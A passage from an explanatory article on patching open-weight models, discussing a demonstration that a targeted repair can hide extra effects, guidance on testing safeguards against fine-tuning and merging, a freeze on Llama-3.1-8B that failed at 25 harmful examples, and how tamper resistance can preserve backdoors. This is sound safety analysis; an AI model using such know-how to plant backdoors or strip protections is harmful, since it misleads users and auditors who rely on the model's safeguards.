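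This is a demonstration on one small model, and Mendoza-Smith found the weights by optimisation rather than by asking a language model to write them. Still, it shows that knowing exactly where a repair acts isn't enough to establish that it's safe, because that doesn't reveal everything the repair does. The methods for finding backdoors in a fine-tune are just as relevant to a patch meant to fix one.

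### What a publisher can check before release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, advises developers to assess the whole range of models that others might make from their weights, not just the version they release. It recommends testing safeguards against fine-tuning, merging, rounding the weights and other changes, and giving auditors full access to the weights and activations. It warns that current safeguards typically fail across this range.

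The same tests make sense for anyone who publishes a repaired model. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of harmful data at which a protection fails as well as the range where it works. For their freeze on Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean reporting that it held at ten harmful examples and failed at 25. Without such a figure, users can't tell whether the protection in a model described as "tamper-resistant" would survive a careless fine-tune, let alone a deliberate attack.

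A repair published as a separate file is easier for others to inspect than one merged into the weights, but also easier to leave out. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image models, points out that stronger resistance to change is desirable when it preserves a protection, but not when it preserves a backdoor, a bias or a restriction that a user has good reason to remove. If developers learn to make weights hard to retrain, they could also make it harder for someone else to repair a fault the developers missed.
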